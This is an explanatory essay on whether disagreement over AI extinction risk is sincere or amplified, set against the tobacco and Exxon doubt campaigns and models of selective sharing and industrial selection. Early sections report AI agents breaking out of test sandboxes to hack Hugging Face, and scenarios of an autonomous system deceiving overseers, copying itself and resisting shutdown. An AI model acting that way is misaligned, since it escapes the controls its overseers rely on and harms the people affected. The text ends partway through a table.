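# Is the Disagreement over AI Extinction Risk Genuine Scientific Dispute or Amplified Doubt?

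## What is in dispute, and what are the rival explanations of it?

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Surveys often combine the two, as in one survey of AI researchers, quoted by the blogger Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, that asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". People in the field call their own estimate their p(doom), short for probability of doom. Some of the best-known researchers put theirs at 10 percent or more, while others with the same training and prizes see nothing to worry about.

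The dispute is about AI systems that do not yet exist. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from the AI company Anthropic prompted the alarm of September 2026, told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He fears superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every area, especially if it arises through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing better AI systems, each generation speeds up the next, and people can no longer supervise the process. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes other routes to catastrophe, in which people use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, or an autonomous system deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists shutdown.

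The numbers people quote are less comparable than they look. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives 25 percent, but for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), says over 10 percent, but only for the next decade. Inside a lab, a figure like 10 percent can simply mean enormous uncertainty. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* goes further and argues that nobody has a framework for assigning such probabilities at all.

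### Who stands where

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio are deeply concerned about AI, and Hinton quit Google in 2023 over his fears about where it was going. LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, now heads a startup, AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

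In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and the two sides interpret the attack very differently. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and that the sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed". Coxon calls the attack a warning shot. Neither disputes that the agents got out, but they disagree about whether better engineering will keep working as the agents get smarter.

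A third group of critics distrusts both the companies and the extinction warnings. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* places them in the AI ethics camp, along with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team until a dispute over a research paper in 2020. They worry about biased hiring software, surveillance, exploited workers and the power of a few technology firms, and some think talk of a hypothetical superintelligence distracts from these problems. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces the superintelligence story to "particular corridors of power" and finds little scientific consensus behind it.

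Most of this third group are also skeptics, if a skeptic is someone who thinks extinction risk is negligible, unsupported or not worth prioritizing now. But they want governments to regulate AI companies more strictly, whereas the investors and officials whom Texas Public Radio groups as the "tech right" want to leave the companies alone. So people who doubt extinction risk don't reliably support policies that benefit the industry, which makes it hard to trace the doubt to a single source.

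### The statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence, 22-word statement asking that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" become a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of three frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models): Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points out that Meta's leaders did not sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that a short preamble gave the statement's purpose as making it easier to voice such worries and opening up discussion.

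The sentence contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy. That is probably why so many people could sign it, but it also limits what can be inferred from their signatures. Someone with a p(doom) of 1 percent and someone with a p(doom) of 50 percent could both honestly have signed it.

Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the warning as a reason for global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that he treated it as the uniform assessment of experts who are deeply divided. Other critics questioned the signers' motives. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, part of the AI ethics camp, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff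 thought the executives were bluffing, though he told the magazine that most of the signers meant well. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, answered that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

### Coxon's resignation

For the next three years the argument stayed mostly among specialists. On September 8, 2026, Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He was 27 and had spent about three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, mainly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of what he wrote. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence, and said that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030 or so. He added that this was not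 a marketing stunt, and that executives who choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press express fear in private.

Hubinger, still at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the belief. He said Anthropic was trying its best, that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and that the risk from present models was low. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). A senior Pentagon official dismissed the whole thing as a "doom loop".

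The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Three days after the resignation, Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency".

Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that companies under pressure to race would start cutting corners. His testimony is therefore good evidence about what people in two labs believe, but much weaker evidence about misconduct, and weaker still about whether the belief is true.

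### Four explanations

One explanation for why informed people disagree so widely is that companies amplify skeptics, giving their views more reach than expert support or evidence would justify. Cigarette makers did this with doubts about whether smoking causes cancer. Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook* (2023) accuses technology firms of copying them, with academics who have corporate ties serving as the helpful scientists. This explanation seems to fit Meta, which employed LeCun and whose leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, but it fits OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rather poorly, since their chief executives signed.

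A second answer turns this around and says that companies amplify fear. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* describes it as the tobacco strategy in reverse: executives talk the danger up where cigarette makers called for more research. Alexander, who thinks the charge is false, separates three versions of it:

- The warnings advertise the product, because an AI that could kill everyone must also be good enough for office work. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues along these lines.
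- The warnings distract the public from harms that AI is already doing.
- The warnings produce regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they govern, here by shutting out smaller rivals and free models.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and co-founder of Coursera, accuses companies of the first and third in NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). The investor Marc Andreessen made the capture charge in 2023, when he wrote of chief executives who wanted a government-blessed cartel. AlgorithmWatch is an unlikely ally for them, but the agreement adds little support because each accuser starts from a grievance against the same firms. Alexander replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the warnings would make a stupid corporate plot. LeCun and Ng both think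 the fear is groundless, but they disagree about whether it helps the companies. LeCun sides with Alexander on this point and calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", while Ng calls them great PR.

LeCun himself offers a third explanation, that philanthropists and their movement amplify fear. He blames effective altruism, a movement that directs giving by estimated impact. Many funders of work on AI catastrophe come from it, and the best-known grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. LeCun told Forlini that effective altruists inside the labs suffer from "paranoia" and that Dario Amodei is "deluded", which is an accusation of sincere error rather than greed. The philanthropic and corporate explanations also overlap in places. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy,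 now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

The remaining possibility is that informed people honestly differ. Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, argue that forecasts about AI rest on assumptions no technical knowledge can settle: whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating. Hinton has attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament, adding that he is "mildly depressed". If he is right, there is less reason to trust either side's estimates. Fisher and Severini also discuss only whether AI will transform society, and people who agree that it will can still disagree about whether humanity would survive.

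### Sincere, amplified, correct

None of the four explanations excludes the others. Suppose a company funds a professor who has doubted superintelligence since graduate school, and a foundation funds another who has feared it for as long. Their disagreement is sincere, the funding gives both of them extra reach, and one of them may be right.

*Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum, 2018) draws a useful distinction between intellectual skepticism, which aims at a better understanding of the subject, and politicized skepticism, which someone voices in public to achieve something else, such as holding off regulation. Baum adds that a single statement can have both motives. In the 1970s, after grand early predictions about AI had failed, a critical report led Britain's research council to sharply cut its funding for the field. A computer scientist who remembers that might, for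 example, sincerely think superintelligence far-fetched and also want colleagues to stop promising it so that the field doesn't lose funding again. People with political motives can also make use of honest skeptics who have none.

Baum works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies such dangers, so he has some stake in people taking them seriously. Still, he declined to say which side was right about superintelligence, and in 2018 he judged that much of the skepticism he saw was honest debate, with only hints of politics. He also allowed that companies might express *concern* for political ends, to look responsible and so avoid regulation, which means the distinction between honest debate and politics applies equally to warnings.

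In most of the public debate, people mix up three separate questions: whether the speaker sincerely holds the view, whether the view gets more attention than it deserves, and whether it is true.

Financial motives are the usual evidence of whether a warning is sincere, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic's stock vests after six months, and Coxon left after four, saying he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. But he kept shares in OpenAI. In November, after being ridiculed for telling a Stanford audience that he liked money, he pledged their whole value to AI safety organizations, as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports. If doom talk is advertising, those shares gave him a motive to exaggerate. But he was also calling for a possible ban on improving the models, which would presumably have lowered the shares' value. The forfeited Anthropic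 stock and the agreement of colleagues who stayed are better evidence that he means what he says.

On the second question, the figure of 100 million readers shows only reach. Whether that reach was excessive depends on how many experts share the view and how good the evidence is. Whether any company or donor was behind it is a separate question.

Whether a warning is sincere or amplified doesn't settle whether it is true. A frightened engineer can be mistaken, and a company that exaggerates a danger to impress investors may still be building something dangerous. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* observes that people take the builders' alarm as proof that the danger is real or as proof of a business motive, depending on what they already believed. Readers interpreted Hubinger's post both ways within days, when Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing.

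The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is one of the few commentators who kept the questions apart that week. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that many people at the labs really believe AI could kill everyone. He disagrees with them because nobody has carefully explained how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting people dead to killing every one of them. He also thinks that a decade of doom talk has made the frontier labs richer, because investors "toss in billions more" each time they hear it. Doom talk could have had that effect without anyone planning it, even if every warning was sincere and Marcus is wrong about the danger.

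## How did tobacco and fossil fuel companies manufacture doubt, and how was it proved?

Comparing AI companies with cigarette makers is useful only if we know what the cigarette makers did and how people found out. Manufactured doubt is doubt that someone produces or spreads to delay regulation, despite contrary evidence they know or could know. Proving it therefore requires evidence of the sponsor's knowledge and purpose, which outsiders can't see.

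### The cigarette makers' plan

Two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published a link between smoking and lung cancer in 1939, and an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed it in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. By late 1953 researchers had also grown tumors on mice by painting their backs with cigarette tar. In mid-December of that year, the heads of four tobacco companies met John Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe the meeting in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) as the start of a campaign that lasted decades.

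Hill convinced the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. They would pay for research and amplify the scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease. This was shrewder than flat denial because smokers had much less reason to distrust a professor than a cigarette company.

On January 4, 1954, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that authorities disagreed on the cause, and that nobody had proved cigarettes were among them. They said they believed their products were harmless, promised to put people's health above every other business concern, and announced a joint research committee. The wording was careful. Some doctors in 1954 did doubt the link, so the claim about disagreement was true,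 and readers could not check what the companies believed.

The new body was the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. The companies publicly said it would fund independent research on whether smoking caused lung cancer. Bero reports in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that researchers who later read the papers of one member company, Brown & Williamson, found that the committee's real job was public relations. Its first scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, had long believed that heredity explained cancer before he took the job.

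The committee had a board of respected scientific advisers, but much of the money bypassed them. From 1966, industry lawyers made many of the funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 the council awarded at least $14.6 million to "special projects", which lawyers helped to choose, design and publicize. Law firms also paid directly for research into genetic factors in lung disease and the effects of stress and low-protein diets on health.

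These are all respectable research questions, but a company could fund work on them indefinitely without learning much about whether cigarettes kill, and meanwhile tell legislators that more research was needed. In *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran the US workplace safety agency, treats this demand for certainty as the core of the strategy. Regulators nearly always have to act before every uncertainty is resolved, so a company can block regulation by persuading them to wait for certainty.

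Michaels took his title from a 1969 Brown & Williamson memo. Its author wrote that "doubt is our product" because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and also a way to establish a controversy. This proves what he thought doubt was for, but the memo alone doesn't prove that he accepted the facts, because he put "body of fact" in quotation marks.

In 1978 Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Ernest Pepples, told his chief executive that the council had begun as a public relations effort, and that its special projects now helped to find scientists who might testify in lawsuits or before legislatures. In 1988 Philip Morris proposed teams of scientists around the world, organized with the help of American lawyers, "to keep the controversy alive" about passive smoking (nonsmokers breathing other people's smoke). Other evidence concerns what the companies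 knew. Some staff wrote "zephyr" for "cancer" in internal memos about health research. A German laboratory that Philip Morris had bought found that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette was more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, and Bero reports that the finding stayed unpublished.

The cigarette makers may not have invented all of these techniques. The sugar industry set up its own research foundation in 1943, and in 1954 the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* points out. *The sugar industry’s efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* argues, against Michaels, that sugar companies devised many of the methods first. Hockett could have brought the techniques from one industry to the other, but his hiring doesn't prove that he did.

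### One funding effect, measured

The memos show what executives wanted, but not whether their money was related to what scientists concluded. Barnes and Bero (1998) measured that relationship in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*. They collected 106 reviews of the evidence on passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors scored the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what hypothesis the study was testing. Separately, one of the two researchers recorded whether each review's authors had taken tobacco money or joined in industry-sponsored activities.

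Of the 106 reviews, 31 were written by industry-affiliated authors, and 29 of those (94 percent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 percent). Barnes and Bero controlled for article quality, peer review, topic and year of publication. Affiliation was the only factor that still predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (95 percent confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

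That figure is easy to misread because an odds ratio isn't a ratio of probabilities. Bero herself later wrote that reviews finding no harm were "about 90 times more likely" to have industry funding. Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely as the others to find no harm (94 percent against 13), which is still a very large gap. The interval is very wide because only two affiliated reviews found harm.

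The study doesn't show why the gap exists. Money may have changed reviewers' conclusions, or the industry may have picked reviewers who had already reached them. Ten unaffiliated reviews also found no harm, so the study doesn't show that every doubter was paid by the industry. There was also more room for honest doubt about passive smoking than about smoking itself. A large European study published in 1998 estimated that nonsmokers married to smokers had a 16 percent higher risk of lung cancer, a small effect in epidemiology. The US Environmental Protection Agency also revised its report on passive smoking in response to criticisms that Bero accepts were valid, some of which presumably came from the industry.

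In at least one case, we can see the sponsor's role in the result. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study linking passive smoking to lung cancer. The industry objected that studies like his misclassified people, for instance by counting some smokers as nonsmokers. Three companies then funded a Japanese study to support the objection, and Covington & Burling, an industry law firm, managed the project. The results came out in 1995 with an industry consultant, Peter Lee, as the only named author. He acknowledged tobacco money but not the lawyers' role. E. Yano, one of the project's original Japanese investigators, had kept the data. In 2005 he reported that Lee had left out data that did not support the objection, and that the full data changed the conclusion.

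### Exxon's two audiences

Some of the same people later worked on climate. Oreskes and Conway describe how Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, ran a research program for the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds before attacking climate science. They think that he and his allies acted mainly out of hostility to government regulation and secondarily for money. A 1993 Mobil advertisement titled "Apocalypse no" quotes another of these physicists, S. Fred Singer, suggesting that modest warming might be beneficial.

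Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, tested whether the company had told the public something different from what its own scientists thought. They gathered 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed articles, 47 other publications, and 36 advertorials (paid advertisements laid out like opinion pieces) in the *New York Times*. They coded whether each document acknowledged that global warming is real and human-caused, doubted this, or did both, and they labeled reasonable doubt separately. They also coded whether it treated warming as serious and as solvable.

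In a 2020 addendum, they searched the newspaper's archive much more widely. Of the 47 peer-reviewed articles that took a position, 83 percent acknowledged human-caused warming, as did 80 percent of the 20 internal documents that took one. Of the 39 advertorials from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72 percent expressed doubt about human-caused warming and 21 percent acknowledged it. A gap this large between articles and advertorials would arise by chance about three times in a billion. In 2017, with fewer advertorials, they had put the share expressing doubt at 81 percent.

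The other results are more mixed. Among advertorials that took a position, the share expressing doubt falls to 51 percent over all years. Exxon's scientists weren't privately certain that warming would be serious. Of the 17 internal documents on that question, eight contained both acknowledgment and doubt. The advertorials also often expressed doubt that anyone could solve the problem at a tolerable cost. This is partly an economic argument, which a company can sincerely make while accepting the science.

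ExxonMobil replied that the study treated two companies as one. Exxon and Mobil merged only in 1999, and before then Mobil ran the *Times* advertorials while Exxon did most of the research. The objection has some merit, because Mobil wasn't contradicting itself if its advertorials disagreed with Exxon's scientists. Supran and Oreskes answer that Mobil was also involved in mainstream climate research, and that the merged company went on expressing doubt. In 2000, for example, it ran an advertorial dismissing a US government climate assessment as putting the "political cart before a scientific horse". The same year, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that burning fossil fuels had caused significant warming.

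To assess how much ExxonMobil knew, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared its forecasts with the temperatures that followed, in their 2023 paper *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. They found 16 projections in 12 documents: seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections and took the other four from outside sources. A projection passed if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between forecast and observed warming included zero.

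Ten of the 16 passed, or 63 percent. Some documents contained several projections for different levels of emissions, and counting each graph or table only once gives 10 of 12, or 83 percent. A model can also get the temperature right for the wrong reason, by assuming too much carbon dioxide and too little warming from it. So the researchers ran a second test on the warming per unit of heating, scaled to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

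implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in heating)

Doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts per square meter of heating. Twelve of the 16 projections passed this test.

They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent means a perfect match with observed temperatures and zero means no better than assuming no warming at all. The company's own models averaged 72 percent. The predictions that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 score between 38 and 66 percent. Exxon's scientists thus predicted warming about as well as anyone. The lowest-scoring of the 16 projections was the earliest, from 1977, which forecast too much warming.

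The scores depend on hindsight, since managers reading a 1982 briefing could not know that its forecast would come true. But they had an estimate as good as any outside the company, with the uncertainty stated. Supran and colleagues show that executives later told the public that the science was too poor to support predictions. That is much harder to excuse than staying silent about the forecasts would have been, because the company's own scientists had already made such predictions.

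Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell fossil fuel shares, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped to pay for the 2023 study. These ties are a good reason to check the researchers' coding, which anyone can do because the documents are public, and ExxonMobil released many of them. Neither study contains a confession like the 1969 memo. The researchers infer that the company misled people because it told scientists and managers one thing and newspaper readers another.

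### What made the verdict secure

Three facts together proved the case against the cigarette makers. Independent researchers had converged on the link between smoking and disease, which the US Surgeon General endorsed in 1964. The companies knew about the link, and their own documents recorded why they wanted doubt. The independent research showed that the scientists the companies paid were wrong, the companies' knowledge showed that the executives were not just mistaken, and the documents showed their purpose. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major companies had broken racketeering law by conspiring to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

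The case against Exxon is nearly as strong on the first two points. Its scientists expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years, and in 1995 the UN's climate panel reported a discernible human influence on the climate. The two studies' conclusion about Exxon's purpose is an inference, though a strong one.

The evidence against both industries took decades to come out. The Surgeon General's report came 25 years after the 1939 paper, and the tobacco companies' documents took even longer to reach outsiders. Whistleblowers circulated some in the mid-1990s, and the first research based on them appeared in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. Millions more became public through a lawsuit by Minnesota and the 1998 settlement between the companies and 46 states, over 40 years after the Plaza Hotel meeting. Journalists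 uncovered Exxon's memos in 2015, 38 years after the first known warnings to its executives in 1977.

Part of the delay was deliberate. The tobacco companies put lawyers in charge of research partly so that they could claim legal privilege over the results. In a 1986 memo, Brown & Williamson's corporate counsel advised that its parent company, British American Tobacco, should stop producing information abroad that would help people suing it.

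In the early years, the absence of incriminating papers is therefore very little evidence of innocence. Suppose an industry is manufacturing doubt, and there is a 10 percent chance that incriminating papers surface within five years. If none do, the odds that it is guilty fall by only a tenth. Their absence isn't evidence of guilt either, since an honest industry would have no such papers to release. The documents that historians rely on also come mostly from companies that were sued or investigated, and Bero notes that nobody has a comparable view inside most other industries. If nobody has found an AI company's version of the 1969 memo, that is roughly what one would expect at this stage whether or not such a memo exists.

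## Can doubt be amplified without any scientist lying?

In 1954 the tobacco companies' research committee sent a pamphlet on the "cigarette controversy" to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. It emphasized research that suited the industry and questioned results that didn't. The scientists behind the favorable studies need not have taken tobacco money or made any mistakes. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner call this tactic selective sharing, which means passing on only those honest results that favor one conclusion.

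It is hard to tell from the historical record how much the tactic mattered. Even doctors and legislators smoked, and tobacco companies gave heavily to politicians, so regulation might have been slow without it. The three philosophers therefore built a computer model in which they could add or remove a propagandist while keeping everything else the same.

### How the model works

Scientists in the model choose between two actions, such as two treatments for a disease. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is a bit better, but the scientists know only that it is either a bit better or a bit worse. Each starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favor B try it a fixed number of times, while those who favor A use A, which produces no evidence about B. All the scientists then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own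 results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. A run ends when everyone has stopped trying B or everyone is at least 99 percent sure that B is better.

Policymakers run no tests. They start out doubting B and hear results from some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every result and shows policymakers only those in which B succeeded less than half the time.

Weatherall and colleagues ran each version about 1,000 times and looked at the runs in which the scientists got the right answer, always at least about 90 percent of the total. Without a propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'. Adding one made the policymakers nearly certain, under many settings, that A was better, while the scientists were nearly certain of the opposite.

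Policymakers are easiest to mislead when they hear from few scientists, when B is only slightly better, and when studies are small. Adding more scientists often makes things worse if each policymaker still listens to the same number, because the newcomers produce more unlucky results for the propagandist to share. Long scientific debates can also do harm because each extra round gives the propagandist more material, even though they often keep scientists from settling too early on a wrong answer.

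These policymakers are rational in a narrow sense. They apply Bayes' rule correctly to each result they receive, but they don't account for why they received it. They also count a result twice if they hear it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the overall pattern was similar.

### Ten studies out of sixty

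A simplified example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose B really works 60 percent of the time, and the rival hypothesis is that it works 50 percent of the time. Scientists run studies of ten trials each. By bad luck alone, about 17 percent of these honest studies will show four successes or fewer. Bayes' rule tells a reader how to respond to each study:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the rate is 0.6 ÷ probability of the result if the rate is 0.5)

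For four successes in ten trials, the multiplier is

(0.6⁴ × 0.4⁶) ÷ 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.544

One such study lowers a policymaker's odds on the truth only modestly, from even to about 0.54 to 1. But the effects multiply, so ten such studies would lower the odds to about 1 to 440. These figures understate the effect, because about a third of the unlucky studies would show three successes or fewer, which would lower the odds further.

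The propagandist needs about sixty studies to find ten like these. Those sixty contain 600 trials and, on average, 360 successes, which together favor the truth by roughly 175,000 to 1. If the policymaker also read studies picked at random, she would typically need about thirty of them, half of everything the scientists produced, to get back to even odds.

If the scientists instead run the same 600 trials as six studies of 100 each, the propagandist has only about a one in ten chance of finding even one study to share, because fewer than 2 percent of studies that size have 49 successes or fewer. This is why Weatherall and colleagues want funders to pay for a few large studies rather than many small ones.

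A propagandist who pays for research has the opposite incentive. With a budget for 1,000 trials, the propagandist does best to run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the failures, so that B seems never to work. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favor B and leave nothing to publish. Weatherall and colleagues call this biased production. They think selective sharing is often the better tactic, since other people pay for the research and nobody can dismiss it as industry science.

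The policymaker could protect herself by finding out how many studies the propagandist chose the ten from. If B worked only half the time, about 23 of the sixty studies would show four successes or fewer. If she learns that only the propagandist's ten did, the same ten results now favor the truth by nearly 5,000 to 1, because ten is surprisingly few.

Real people don't update their beliefs like simulated ones, but there is some experimental evidence that industry messages affect them. *Manufacturing doubt* reports five randomized trials on the risks of products such as tobacco, alcohol and fossil fuels. In all, 3,284 people saw messages from industry-sponsored organizations and 3,297 saw messages from independent ones. Those who saw the industry messages were more uncertain about the risk, or more likely to be sure of something false, and the effect was larger among people who knew less about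 the subject. The trials compared whole messages, so they don't isolate the effect of choosing which studies to share.

### Choosing scientists instead of results

A sponsor can also intervene earlier, by deciding whose research gets done. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how a company can do this without changing anyone's mind, by funding scientists whose methods or views already suit it.

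Their main case is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Many cardiologists expected the drugs to prevent heart attacks, because most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat. In the late 1970s, researchers disagreed about how to test this. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which was slow and expensive. Others, such as Joel Morganroth, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

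Drug companies funded the second group. Morganroth recommended much the same methods before and after he worked with the companies. After R. A. Winkle, another early enthusiast, noticed possible deadly side effects, he began testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies canceled his contracts. The researchers who kept their funding published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Their way of measuring success became standard even among scientists without industry money.

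In 1989 a large randomized trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Many of the industry-funded researchers helped lead that trial, which is good evidence that they were sincere.

To rule out the possibility that money had unconsciously swayed these researchers, Holman and Bruner simulated a community in which it couldn't. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. Patients get better 45 percent of the time with the drug and 50 percent of the time without it. The researchers use different methods, so the drug looks better to some than to others. A company funds those whose methods make the drug look better. The money pays for extra trials and has no direct effect on what anyone believes. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement is more likely to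 learn methods from a productive colleague than from an unproductive one.

Even modest funding made the community less likely to settle on the right answer. When all the researchers used the same methods, the company had nobody to select, so its money made no difference. But variety in methods sometimes led the community to the wrong answer even without a company, so a mistaken consensus doesn't prove that a sponsor was involved.

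Holman and Bruner then added to their model a public agency that funded the most productive researchers. This made matters worse, because company funding had already made its recipients more productive. The agency helped only when it ignored company-funded work in deciding whom to support.

The selected research doesn't have to be misleading in itself. The tobacco committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. His finding was correct, and it gave the companies another cause of cancer to point to. *Industrial Distraction* (2024) examines a similar case, in which Coca-Cola funded independent research on exercise. Exercise does matter to health, but attention to it can shift the blame for public health problems from sugary drinks to sedentary lives.

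### Balance in the news

Journalists can distort the evidence without trying to promote a particular view. In one version of their model, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result from each side in every round. Policymakers still moved toward the truth when the scientists did. But compared with reporting two results picked at random, reporting both sides slowed policymakers down and never made their beliefs more accurate.

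Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, looked for this pattern in real coverage of global warming. They took about one in six of the 3,543 news stories on the subject that appeared in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 stories in their sample that dealt with whether humans contribute to warming:

- 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the claim that natural variation explains everything.
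- 35 percent gave both views but emphasized human causes.
- 6 percent emphasized doubt about human causes.
- 6 percent presented only human causes.

The second kind of story was closest to the science, judged by the UN climate panel's reports. Most coverage in 1988 and 1989 had emphasized human causes. Coverage shifted to balance in 1990, as a small group of skeptics became prominent in the news, so the reporters' habits may not fully explain the change. Industry groups did hope to exploit those habits. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a plan, leaked in 1998, to recruit scientists who already shared the industry's views and train them in public relations. One of its measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

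The study has a weakness that matters for AI too. Boykoff and Boykoff also complained that 78 percent of the stories about what to do balanced urgent, mandatory action against cautious, voluntary action. Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post, accepts that there was false balance about the science but objects that the study confused scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. Scientists can establish that humans are warming the planet, but whether emissions cuts should be mandatory also depends on costs and values. An earlier post, Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), reports that surveys had repeatedly found the American public accepting that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. If so, the balanced stories may have misled readers less than the percentages suggest.

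Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, counted people instead of stories. They compared 386 prominent climate contrarians with the 386 most-cited climate scientists across about 100,000 English-language media articles. The results depend heavily on which outlets and which people they included:

| Comparison | Articles naming contrarians | Articles naming scientists |
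| --- | --- | --- |
| All outlets, 386 people in each group | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| 30 mainstream outlets, 386 in each group | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 30 mainstream outlets, 224 published researchers in each group | 1,619 | 2,235 |

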